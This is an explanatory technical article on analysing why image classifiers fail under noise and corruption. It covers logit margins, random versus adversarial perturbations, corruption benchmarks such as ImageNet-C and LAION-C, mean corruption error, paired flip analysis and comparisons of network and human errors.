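# Noise robustness analysis of image classifiers: finding the causes of wrong predictions

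## What noise robustness means and what counts as a cause

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "stop sign". Noise robustness is how reliably it keeps returning the right label when something disturbs the photograph, such as sensor grain in poor light, fog, heavy compression, or pixel changes that an attacker has worked out in advance. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A wrong answer on a noisy image therefore comes with no explanation, and noise robustness analysis tries to find one.

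Image disturbances can severely reduce a classifier's accuracy. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained a network on microscope images of tissue. Its balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) was 88.55% on clean images, but averaged only 24.89% on images altered by noise, blur, compression and similar disturbances. Guessing would give 11%. Weather can cause the same problem for vehicle cameras. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) tests traffic-sign classifiers in simulated weather and finds rain harder to handle than snow.

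### How a classifier reaches an answer

A colour photograph 224 pixels square enters the network as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The network transforms them in stages called layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, and each new number is the activation of one unit. A unit typically computes a weighted sum of its inputs, using weights adjusted during training, and then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero.

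In a convolutional network, a small set of weights called a filter slides across the whole image and produces an activation at every position, forming a grid called a feature map. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) explain in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that all units in a feature map detect the same feature, wherever it appears in the image, because they share the same weights. Vision transformers, the other common design, cut the image into patches and mix information between patches at each layer. Their activations are arranged by patch.

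The last layer turns the final activations, h, into one score for each class, called a logit. The logit for class c is z_c = w_c · h. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes w_c as the direction along which the network reads evidence for that class. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. Suppose a clean panda photograph scores 9.1 for "panda" and 7.4 for "monkey", its nearest rival. The margin is 1.7 and the answer is right. If noise changes the scores to 6.0 and 6.8, the margin falls to −0.8 and the answer is wrong. Accuracy reflects only the change of sign, while the margin also measures the size of the drop, here 2.5, which an explanation has to account for. Noise can lower the margin by lowering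 the correct class's score or by raising a rival's. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in an extended study with the same title as the 2018 one, found both effects in a panda image that an attacker had altered. Some units failed to detect the outline of the panda's ear, and others detected a monkey's face that was not there.

### Random noise, corruptions and adversarial perturbations

Random noise changes each pixel by an amount drawn from a probability distribution, usually a Gaussian. A corruption is any disturbance that does not depend on the classifier and leaves the correct label unchanged, such as blur, fog or compression. Random noise is also a corruption, but it is worth treating separately because it has no spatial structure and there is a theory of how much of it a classifier can tolerate.

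Adversarial attacks use the classifier itself to calculate a perturbation. The usual method, projected gradient descent, calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the classifier's error. It then changes every pixel slightly in that direction and repeats, keeping each one within a fixed distance of its original value. Mouton and colleagues set that distance at 4 of the 255 brightness levels, a nearly invisible change. Within that limit, a strong set of attacks cut the accuracy of their ordinarily trained networks to 0.04% or less.

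A small adversarial perturbation can change a classifier's label when random noise of the same size has no effect. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, explained this geometrically. They treated an image as a point in a space of d dimensions, one for each number in the image, and assumed that the boundary between two labels is nearly flat around that point. An adversarial perturbation goes straight to the boundary. Only about 1/√d of the length of a random perturbation leads towards the boundary, so the noise must be about √d times longer to cross it. For ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, √d is roughly 400. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the relation to other kinds of random noise.

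If an attacker can search within m randomly chosen dimensions, the factor drops to √(d/m), so control over 1% of the dimensions reduces it to 10. Noise that is almost entirely random can therefore still be dangerous. Fawzi and colleagues found that the measured ratio stayed within about 10% of the prediction for the convolutional networks of the time. The theory does not cover fog or blur, which change images in directions that are neither random nor chosen to fool the classifier.

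Papers use the terms "noise", "corruption" and "adversarial" inconsistently. Fawzi and colleagues write of "random noise" and "worst-case noise". *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) groups adversarial and random disturbances as "input corruptions", and *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) calls crafted perturbations "adversarial noise". In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) instead use "adversarial noise" for random noise drawn independently at each pixel from a distribution that a second network has learned in order to fool the first. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, use "adversarial" for training on plain blur and Gaussian noise. The best-known work with "noise robustness" in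 its title, the 2018 study by Liu and colleagues with its 2020 extension, examines only adversarial examples, so a reader interested in grainy photographs could easily misapply its findings.

This confusion matters because what holds for one disturbance often does not hold for others. Rusak and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with one trained on adversarial examples. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the ordinary network scored 39.2% and the adversarially trained one 29.1%, so training against attacks had made the network less accurate under corruption. Mouton and colleagues found the reverse on four of their five medical datasets. On retinal scans, adversarial training raised accuracy under corruption from 27.72% to 60.90%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by about ten points. The two experiments differ in images, resolution, network and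 training recipe, and neither shows which of these differences determines whether adversarial training helps or hurts.

Robustness to one type of corruption also does not always carry over to others. Gao and colleagues trained a vision transformer further on blurred photographs, which raised its accuracy on new blurred photographs from 64.9% to 75.3% but made little or no difference on noisy ones. Training on noise had similarly little effect on blur. Rusak and colleagues, however, found that well-tuned Gaussian noise training raised average accuracy on corruptions other than noise from 42.3% to 47.1%. Such an average can hide losses on particular corruptions. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that noise training and adversarial training both significantly reduced accuracy under severe fog and severe loss of contrast.

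Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, studied the same question using the internal activations of small networks. They recorded how a disturbance shifted the activations of one layer, injected random noise with the same pattern of variation into that layer, and retrained the layers after it. Noise patterned on one attack that uses the network's weights protected about equally well against other such attacks, but noise patterned on one natural corruption mostly gave no protection against another. Gaussian noise behaved more like an attack than like a natural corruption. Against a strong attack called AutoPGD, networks with Gaussian-patterned noise kept 33% accuracy, compared with 25% for networks with noise patterned on AutoPGD itself.

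There is also some evidence that the failures have different origins. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the layer just before the logits, which cut clean accuracy from 89.1% to 57.6%. Accuracy on corrupted images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, but accuracy under adversarial attack fell only from 13.8% to 11.5%. They infer that adversarial weakness is not just due to a shortage of capacity. That may be right, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because accuracy under attack was already so low that it had little room to fall.

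### What "cause" can mean

A misclassification can be explained in at least three ways. Suppose a classifier labels a stop sign in a snowstorm as a speed limit sign. One explanation is that snow hid the corner of the sign, which is a property of the image. Another is that a feature map in the network normally responds to that corner but did not respond here. A third is that the training set contained only summer photographs. All three explanations may be correct, and each suggests a different repair.

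*RBT4DNN* (2025), a method that generates test images from written requirements, provides an example of the first kind. ImageNet classifiers misclassified an image of a moth on a daisy, in which both objects were prominent and had their own labels, but the classifier could give only one. The study also lists limits of the dataset, and of the particular networks' architecture or training, as possible sources of its failures. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) looks for the fault within the network. It divides a classifier into an encoder, which turns the image into features, and a head, which turns the features into a label, and attributes 8 misclassifications to the encoder and 14 to the head.

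An experiment by Mouton and colleagues gives unusually direct evidence that training can cause wrong predictions. They took correctly classified medical images, perturbed each one until the network assigned it to a randomly chosen wrong class, and relabelled it as that class. To a specialist, the resulting dataset would look like the original with scrambled labels. A new network trained on it still reached 59.24% accuracy on the clean tissue images, compared with 11% for guessing. It could only have learned this from patterns in the perturbations. Training data can thus contain patterns that no human recognises but that predict the label well, and ordinary training encourages a network to rely on them even though a tiny disturbance can reverse them.

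### Observation and intervention

When the same network processes a clean image and its noisy version, many units' activations differ, but the unit that changed most may not have caused the wrong prediction. Suppose a network's margin equals 2a − 4.5, where a is the activation of one unit, and a second unit, b, has no effect on the logits. On the clean image a is 3 and b is 1, so the margin is 1.5. On the noisy image a is 2 and b is 9, so the margin is −0.5 and the prediction is wrong. Unit b changed eight times as much as unit a, yet only restoring a to its clean value corrects the prediction.

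Real networks contain units like b. Liu and colleagues found that the most active unit in a ResNet-101 shown a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog was one that detects balls. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) applies the same caution when it defines robustness. It counts a feature as robust to a corruption if the normalised distance between its clean and corrupted values stays below a threshold γ, and it notes that this property is independent of any effect on the prediction.

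A unit's activation may also track the error without causing it, because a change in an earlier layer causes both. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) is about language models, but its argument applies to any layered network. It uses three questions from Judea Pearl, in order: whether A goes along with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B in this particular case. Evidence that answers one question is not enough to support a claim about the next. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that an observer can read out of activations from information that the network uses.

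An intervention changes one thing, lets the rest of the computation run as before, and compares the outcomes. In the example above, it separated a from b at once, which no amount of recording could have done without knowledge of the formula. Neural networks are easy to intervene on because an analyst can run the same image again with a single activation replaced. Testing the effect of training is harder because it requires training a second network. Joshi and colleagues point out that an intervention establishes an effect under the conditions tested, which leaves open whether other parts of the network would have served as well and whether the effect holds on new inputs.

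Gao and colleagues provide both kinds of evidence. They intervened by changing the training, and accuracy on blurred images rose. They also observed that the retrained networks gave the correct class a higher probability from the middle-to-late layers onward. This suggests where the improvement arises, but they did not test it by altering those layers, and they say the mechanism still needs investigation.

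### The order of work

An analyst first chooses the disturbances, because a finding about blur may not hold for noise. The analyst then measures the margin of each image with and without the disturbance, to find the images whose predictions the disturbance changed from right to wrong. The next step is to locate the failure in the image, which comes before searching the network because it can require only altering regions and running the classifier again. Searching the network requires access to the activations, and it identifies a layer or a group of units that may be the cause. The analyst tests this possible cause by changing it and measuring the effect on the margin.

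The last step is to check whether the explanation predicts failures on images or models that were not used to form it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) would give this step more weight than the previous one. It notes that other sciences often rely on correlation, and it aims to predict a model's response to unseen inputs without requiring an intervention. That standard is reasonable for someone who only needs a warning that a classifier is about to fail, but repairing the classifier still requires knowing which change would help.

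## Choosing the noise and corruptions to test

Two software libraries can produce visibly different images from the same setting, such as "Gaussian blur, severity 3". An analyst who wants to explain a wrong prediction, or compare it with published results, needs to know exactly how the image was corrupted, how strong the corruption was, and whether the classifier was trained on anything similar.

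### How to make a noisy image

Let x be one number in the image, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Additive Gaussian noise replaces it with

x′ = clip(x + σn, 0, 1)

Here n is a fresh random draw for every pixel and colour, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the strength. The clip operation turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1, since an ordinary image file cannot store such values. Clipping can shift the noise's average away from zero. In a pure white sky, positive draws change nothing and negative draws darken the pixel, so with σ = 0.2 the sky's average brightness falls to about 0.92. The classifier is then tested on a sky that is darker as well as grainy.

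Shot noise imitates the random arrival of photons at a camera sensor. If a fully bright pixel collects λ photons on average, then

x′ = clip(k/λ, 0, 1), where k is a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean λx

Before clipping, shot noise has a standard deviation of √(x/λ) at a pixel of brightness x. The noise is therefore largest in bright areas but does most damage in dark ones, where it is larger relative to the pixel's value. With λ = 25, a pixel of brightness 0.04 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, as large as the pixel's own value. Impulse noise, which bit errors can cause, replaces each value with either 0 or 1 with probability p and leaves most values unchanged.

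Real cameras produce a mix of these noise types. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) simulates a high ISO setting by combining a fixed amount of photon noise with a varying amount of Gaussian electronic noise. To simulate low light, it darkens the image before adding both.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, so it removes detail where noise adds it. Defocus blur averages over a disc and motion blur along a line. Frosted-glass blur shuffles nearby pixels, and for some training methods it behaves more like noise than like blur. Weather corruptions cover the scene with snow, frost or fog. The standard optical model of fog, which Kar and colleagues use, is

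I = R·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

where R is the clean pixel, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance to the object and β the fog's density. With β = 0.05 per metre, 61% of the light from an object 10 metres away gets through, but only 5% from one at 60 metres. Digital corruptions come from processing the image, and include JPEG compression, pixelation and loss of contrast.

### ImageNet-C and two successors

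Most tests use the corruptions defined in ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 corruptions from the noise, blur, weather and digital families to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five severities. This gives 75 conditions, each with 50,000 images according to *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026). Hendrycks and Dietterich varied the corruptions at random where they could, so the fog, for example, differs between photographs. They also supplied four extra corruptions so that researchers could tune a method without using the test corruptions, which is why some later papers count 19. Results are usually reported as mean corruption error, which measures a classifier's errors relative to those of an older network.

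ImageNet-C is still in use. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports results on it and on the two successors below. ImageNet-C applies each corruption separately, so, as *TESTNAV* (2026) points out, it cannot capture interactions between corruptions. A photograph taken at night, for example, is often dark, grainy and compressed at once.

A more serious problem is that training images can resemble the test corruptions. Developers often train on altered copies of their images, a practice called augmentation, and many leave out the exact ImageNet-C corruptions to keep the test fair. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed that this precaution is too weak. They trained small networks on images made by overlaying shifted copies of a photograph. The networks became much better at classifying images with motion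 blur, which was not in their training data, presumably because overlaid shifted copies look like motion blur. Training on images with changed colours did not produce this improvement.

Two transformations counted as similar if they caused similar average shifts in the last hidden layer of a network. Error on a corruption depended on its distance to the closest training transformation, and hardly at all on its distance to the average one. The rank correlation between closest distance and error exceeded 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions. A few near matches were enough, since training on about 100 well-chosen transformations beat AugMix, a popular recipe that would normally have produced about 5 million.

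Mintun and colleagues then built ImageNet-C-bar. They wrote 30 new corruptions, including checkerboards, sparkles and concentric sine waves, and kept the ten that lay farthest from ImageNet-C by this kind of measure. They set the severities so that the new test would be about as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinary ResNet-50, whose error was 57.7% on the new test and 58.1% on the old one. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, cut the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new test. The reduction shrank from 8.9 points to 5.3 for AugMix, and from 9.3 to 3.8 for the noise training of Rusak and colleagues. Five models that owed their robustness mainly to other things showed no consistent loss, which supports the explanation that augmentation helps more when it resembles the test corruptions.

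The choice of the ten corruptions also affects the results. Without two of them, the methods Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment would have scored practically the same as the ordinary network. A method's rank on any one benchmark depends partly on how well its training images happen to match that benchmark.

ImageNet-3DCC addresses the lack of realism. ImageNet-C blurs or fogs an image without accounting for distance. Kar and colleagues use a second network to estimate the depth of each pixel, then make distant objects foggier or keep one part of the scene in focus while blurring the rest. They also add corruptions missing from ImageNet-C, such as video compression and transmission errors.

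To check realism, they compared their focus effects on 200 images with those of Adobe After Effects, a commercial program. A test network's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80. That network estimated surface orientation, so the check is indirect for classification. Classifiers rank in broadly the same order on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-3DCC, with some exceptions. For example, the network from Rusak and colleagues beat AugMix on ImageNet-C but roughly tied with it on ImageNet-3DCC.

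### LAION-C and classifiers trained on the web

All three benchmarks rest on the assumption that the training photographs were clean. That was mostly reasonable for ImageNet, but many classifiers now learn from hundreds of millions of images collected from the web with little filtering. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection, LAION-400M, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and pixelated pictures. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model saw these corruptions during training.

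Li and colleagues' replacement uses six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. They applied each one at five severities to 273 images from each of 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat", which gives about 131,000 test images. They tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Each person saw 600 images for 2.5 seconds apiece and chose among the 16 classes, which gives 11,400 trials in total.

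The table gives accuracy averaged over severities. The model column shows the best of the 18 models whose scores the study lists by distortion.

| Distortion | What it does, from mildest to strongest | Best model | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces tiles with other pictures of similar colour; 4 × 4 to 28 × 28 tiles | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and misaligns the colours; 4 to 20 regions | 78.2% | 78.7% |
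| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short line segments; 224 to 60 columns | 58.2% | 55.3% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid by growing amounts | 98.6% | 63.4% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% |

The best single model, a large vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5%. The best human score was 55.2%, the average human score was 47.0%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best human observers, whereas people were far ahead in earlier studies. If anything, the comparison favours the humans, because each participant saw only two of the six distortions and the 55.2% combines the best person's score on each distortion.

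However, the models' advantage comes almost entirely from the last three rows and may not reflect better recognition of the object. At the highest severity, shapes and stickers hide more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models use bits of the background. Models and people also made mistakes on different images, which fits this explanation.

Li and colleagues computed a Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections as a trained network represents them. The distance from LAION images was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This gives some support to their claim that the LAION-C distortions are unfamiliar, but the distance compares whole collections, and Mintun and colleagues had found that a few close matches in training can be enough to improve accuracy on a corruption. The lower accuracy on LAION-C is also weak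 evidence of unfamiliarity, because a distortion can be hard when it destroys more of the picture.

The distorted images still contain plenty of usable information. After further training on images with the same six distortions, one vision transformer's average score rose from 57% to 88%. That gain also gives an idea of how much training on the test distortions can inflate a score.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro have long since been replaced, so their scores of 54.1% and 50.2% don't describe current models. More recent work on other tests suggests that everyday disturbances still harm models trained on web-scale data. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined six large models from OpenAI and Meta under nine kinds of common edit, such as compression and changes of brightness. It found that the models were generally not robust and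 that the edits lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on them.

### Which disturbances to choose

For a classifier that is already in use, the best disturbances to test are the ones its camera will produce. These are expensive to collect, so it helps to know how well synthetic ones can replace them. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, using 44 models and recaptures, which are new photographs of ImageNet pictures shown on a screen or printed on paper. For each model, they took the clean images it classified correctly and ranked them by the average probability it gave the correct class under 18 synthetic corruptions.

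Checking the riskiest fifth of images uncovered 67% of the failures on mild screen recaptures and 45% on mild prints. Ranking by the model's confidence on the clean image found 58% and 36%. Giving each image the score of another from the same class removed most of the benefit, so the benefit depended on the individual image and not just its class. Under the most extreme print conditions, the risk ranking was barely better than chance. Synthetic corruptions can thus help select images for a physical test, at least a mild one, but cannot replace it.

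Artificial distortions are useful for testing whether a model copes with disturbances that were absent from its training data. If a camera only needs to work in fog, it is fair to test its model on fog even if the model was trained on foggy photographs, but a good result would be poor evidence that the model can handle an unfamiliar disturbance. To support that claim, Mintun and colleagues recommend keeping a separate set of dissimilar corruptions, just as developers keep a separate set of test images. With web-scale training data, nobody can be certain that a corruption is new, so it is safer to describe it as unlikely to have appeared in training.

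The remaining choice is between fixed severities and a continuous range. Fixed levels make results comparable across papers, but a severity number doesn't reliably indicate how much an image changes. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) applied ImageNet-C's recipes to photographs from another dataset and measured how much each level changed them. With Gaussian noise, the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 22.3 decibels at severity 1 to 10.6 at severity 5, equivalent to typical pixel errors of about 8% and 29% of the brightness range. JPEG compression at severity 5 scored 24.4 decibels, so by this measure the strongest compression altered the image less than the weakest noise did. A measure designed to follow human perception ranked those two in the opposite order. A higher level can also be weaker, as with elastic distortion,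 which was much stronger at severity 2 than at severity 3 on all three of the paper's measures.

Accuracy at severity 3 is therefore weak evidence that a classifier tolerates blur better than noise. Kar and colleagues partly avoided this problem by matching each of their levels to the corresponding ImageNet-C level on a measure of structural similarity. For tracing a single failure, a continuous range is more useful than fixed levels, because the analyst can raise σ in small steps to find the point at which the prediction changes. The images just before and after that point differ very little, so there are fewer differences to examine inside the network. Running both kinds of test has little downside if the analyst reports σ or another measured strength along with the level.

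### How the test itself goes wrong

Shrinking an image weakens any noise already added to it. Going from 896 to 224 pixels across averages each 4 × 4 block into one pixel, and averaging 16 independent draws divides their standard deviation by 4, so noise with σ = 0.2 reaches the classifier with σ of roughly 0.05. Enlarging an image blurs single-pixel noise into larger blotches. A network that takes 448-pixel images and one that takes 224-pixel images can therefore receive different noise from the same file. Adding noise before resizing is right for simulating a camera, because real sensor noise arises at that stage. For a comparison with benchmark results, the noise has to be added after the image is resized to the benchmark's size.

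Networks are also trained on inputs with a particular scale. Preprocessing for ImageNet usually subtracts an average from each colour and divides by about 0.225. Noise added with σ = 0.1 after that step has a σ of only 0.0225 on the original scale, less than a quarter of what the analyst intended. Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 at that stage would be worse, because it would erase the differences among all pixels darker than average. Running the clean image through the entire noisy pipeline with the strength set to zero catches most such mistakes. If the logits differ from those of the ordinary clean run, something other than noise is changing the image.

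Saving the noisy image can change it again, because compression tends to remove fine grain. ImageNet-C consists of lightly compressed JPEG files, so its Gaussian noise images also carry slight compression damage, as Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge. Mintun and colleagues corrupted their images in memory instead, and they warn that the difference can affect results, especially for corruptions with fine detail. If the noisy image has been compressed, the clean image it is compared with should be compressed in the same way.

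Random noise also has to be reproducible. Wei and colleagues did not keep the random seeds for their synthetic corruptions, so nobody can regenerate exactly the same images. This hardly matters for average accuracy, but it matters for explaining why one image failed, because another draw of equally strong noise might leave the prediction correct.

The best-known error is training on the same corruptions used in the test, and Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to declare it when they do this. The findings on near matches mean that researchers should also declare training transformations that only resemble the test corruptions.

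Finally, some severities are too high to be useful. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out ImageNet-C's severity 5 because the corruption often obscures the object. A corruption should leave the correct label unchanged, and it no longer does so once people can't see the object. A wrong answer on such an image can be explained without examining the network, but a right answer may require examining it, since the classifier could have got the answer from the background. Showing a few people a sample of the noisy images, without the clean versions, is the simplest way to set an upper limit before the analysis begins.

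## Measuring the damage and the distance to a wrong answer

The simplest measure of damage is the robustness gap, which is accuracy on clean images minus accuracy on their corrupted versions. An ordinary ResNet-50 labels about 76% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, and Rusak and colleagues measured 39.2% on corrupted ones, so its gap is about 37 points. The gap depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy on clean images. A classifier that guesses at random has a gap of zero, because noise cannot make it worse. A weak network can also have a smaller gap than a strong one, even when the strong one is more accurate under every corruption.

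### Mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed mean corruption error, the usual score on ImageNet-C, to combine corruptions of unequal difficulty, since fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change of brightness does. They divided a classifier's errors under each corruption by those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network from 2012. For one corruption,

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

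where E₁ to E₅ are the classifier's error rates at the five severities and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The mean corruption error is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions.

In an invented example, a model's error rates under one corruption are 30, 40, 55, 72 and 88%, which sum to 285. If the reference model's error rates sum to 435, the corruption error is 285/435, or 65.5%.

*Suppress and Diversify* lists recent scores for networks trained without its own method. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.7, and ConvNeXt-base, a convolutional network from 2022, scores 53.6. These scores are relative to AlexNet, which scores 100 by definition. The ResNet-50's 76.7 means that its errors are, on average, about three-quarters as frequent as AlexNet's. It mislabels about 61% of the corrupted photographs.

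Training alone can account for much of the difference between an old network and a new one. The same ResNet-50 scores 66.5 on ImageNet-C after a modern recipe with longer training and stronger augmentation. Its score on ImageNet-C-bar, which was deliberately made dissimilar to ImageNet-C, fell even further, from 79.4 to 66.1, so the improvement probably doesn't depend on the new augmentations resembling ImageNet-C.

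The average can hide a serious weakness to one type of corruption. With the modern recipe, MobileNetV2, a small network, scores 86.1 overall but 115.6 on pixelation, so it makes more errors on pixelated images than AlexNet does.

Mean corruption error also falls when a classifier is more accurate on clean images. To separate robustness from clean accuracy, Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a relative version that subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. Suppose the model in the example has a clean error of 20% and the reference 45%. The ratio becomes (285 − 100)/(435 − 225), or 88.1%, so corruption reduces the model's accuracy nearly as much as the reference's. They found no progress on this measure from AlexNet to the ResNets of the time. The later networks made fewer errors on corrupted images mainly because they made fewer errors on all images.

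Two classifiers' scores are comparable only if both were tested on the same files. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues tested an ImageNet network trained with and without Gaussian noise. When they added Gaussian noise to the test images in memory, training with noise raised accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5%. On the images that come with ImageNet-C, it raised accuracy only from 36.6% to 40.3%, because those images had been slightly compressed.

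### Broken and mended images

None of these scores identifies the images that changed. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly when they are clean and 600 when they are noisy. It would be natural to assume that noise broke 200 predictions, but the paired results might look like this:

| | Right when noisy | Wrong when noisy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 570 | 230 | 800 |
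| Wrong when clean | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Noise made 230 correct predictions wrong and 30 wrong predictions correct. The robustness gap of 20 points reflects only the net loss of 200. The same totals could come from 200 predictions becoming wrong and none becoming correct, or from 400 becoming wrong and 200 becoming correct, which would indicate a far less stable classifier. The 230 images whose predictions became wrong are the ones to examine for the effects of noise. The 170 images misclassified both with and without noise need a different explanation.

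In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) separated these groups for 13 models that answer questions about images. They used 849 multiple-choice questions, 19 corruptions and five severities. On average, 39.9% of answers stayed right, 12.0% went from right to wrong, 4.8% went from wrong to right and 43.2% stayed wrong. Accuracy fell by only 7.2 points, although corruption made almost a quarter of the initially right answers wrong.

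These rates do not indicate how often such models fail in ordinary use, because Sui and colleagues chose questions on which three small models changed their answers under corruption. Multiple choice also makes it easier to correct a wrong answer by chance. With four options, a model that switches at random from a wrong answer to another option has a one in three chance of picking the right one, compared with one in 999 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

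That chance effect may also explain an odd result in the same study. As severity rose, a reliability score for the models' answers got worse on questions they had originally answered correctly but better on those they had got wrong. Sui and colleagues interpret the improvement as instability, which seems right because a stronger blur adds no information about the picture.

They also followed each question through all five severities to distinguish answers that went wrong and later recovered from answers that stayed wrong. An analyst can do the same with images. A prediction that becomes wrong at severity 2 and stays wrong is better to trace than one that is right again at severity 3, because the temporary error may depend on the particular noise in one copy.

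Hendrycks and Dietterich's flip probability is the share of cases in which the predicted label changes, whether or not either label is correct. For noise, they compare each noisy copy with the clean image. In the table above, the flip probability would be at least 26%, and higher if any of the 170 images that stayed wrong went from one wrong label to another. Computing it doesn't require correct labels, so an analyst can measure it on unlabelled photographs from a camera in use.

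### Which wrong class the network chooses

A confusion matrix shows which classes a classifier confuses. Each row stands for a true class and each column for a predicted one, and each cell holds the share of the row's images that received the column's label. The matrix is often asymmetric. For example, noise might cause a classifier to label 12% of bears as dogs but only 2% of dogs as bears.

Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, compared this lopsidedness in people and networks. Their data covered 16 classes, 12 kinds of image disturbance and about 83,000 human trials. They measured breadth, the share of class pairs with any difference between the two directions, and strength, the average size of the difference in those pairs. In the bear and dog example, the difference is 10 points.

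People showed a difference in more class pairs than networks did (71% versus 54%), but their differences were smaller on average (4.2 points versus 14.1). So when a network fails, it tends to assign many images to a few classes. Networks trained on a single kind of distortion or on a mixture of noises showed even smaller differences than people, at 3.0 and 2.5 points respectively, and in fewer class pairs, at 50% and 58%.

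The difference in strength is more reliable than the difference in breadth. Breadth counts a pair even if its two directions differ by a tiny amount, so it rises with the number of trials, and individual people had lower breadth than the pooled human data. But every person's average strength was between 2.4 and 4.3 points, while ordinary networks and one large group of distortion-trained networks were between 12.1 and 15.4.

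The classes that a network wrongly predicts most often also depend on the type of disturbance. On a scale where 1 means that the most common wrong answer was always the same class, the networks scored between 0.21 and 0.46 and people scored 0.73. If Gaussian noise makes a network label everything "dog", blur may therefore not do the same.

When tracing an error to its cause, the analyst can use the wrong class the model predicted as the rival class in the margin. If noise changed the prediction to "dog" for 90 of the 230 broken images in the earlier example, those 90 may share a cause and are worth examining together. The analyst can then check whether noise raised the logit for "dog" or lowered the logits of the correct classes.

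### Whether people fail on the same images

If people can still read a noisy image that the network gets wrong, the fault is more likely to lie in the network or its training. Error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced, measures how far two observers fail on the same images. It uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and p_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Suppose a network is right on 80% of images and a person on 70%. Unrelated errors would give p_exp = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If they agree on 75% of images, κ is 0.13/0.38, or 0.34. A κ of 0 means they agree only as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

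Kappa only partly corrects for accuracy. If a network is right on 95% of images and a person on 55%, one must be right and the other wrong on at least 40% of them, so κ cannot exceed 0.12 even if the person is also wrong on every image the network gets wrong. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concludes that such differences in accuracy at least partly explain the low consistency that earlier work found between networks and people.

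*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing images that people classify correctly half the time. Kappa can then be read as the share of a person's right and wrong responses that the network in effect copied, regardless of the network's accuracy.

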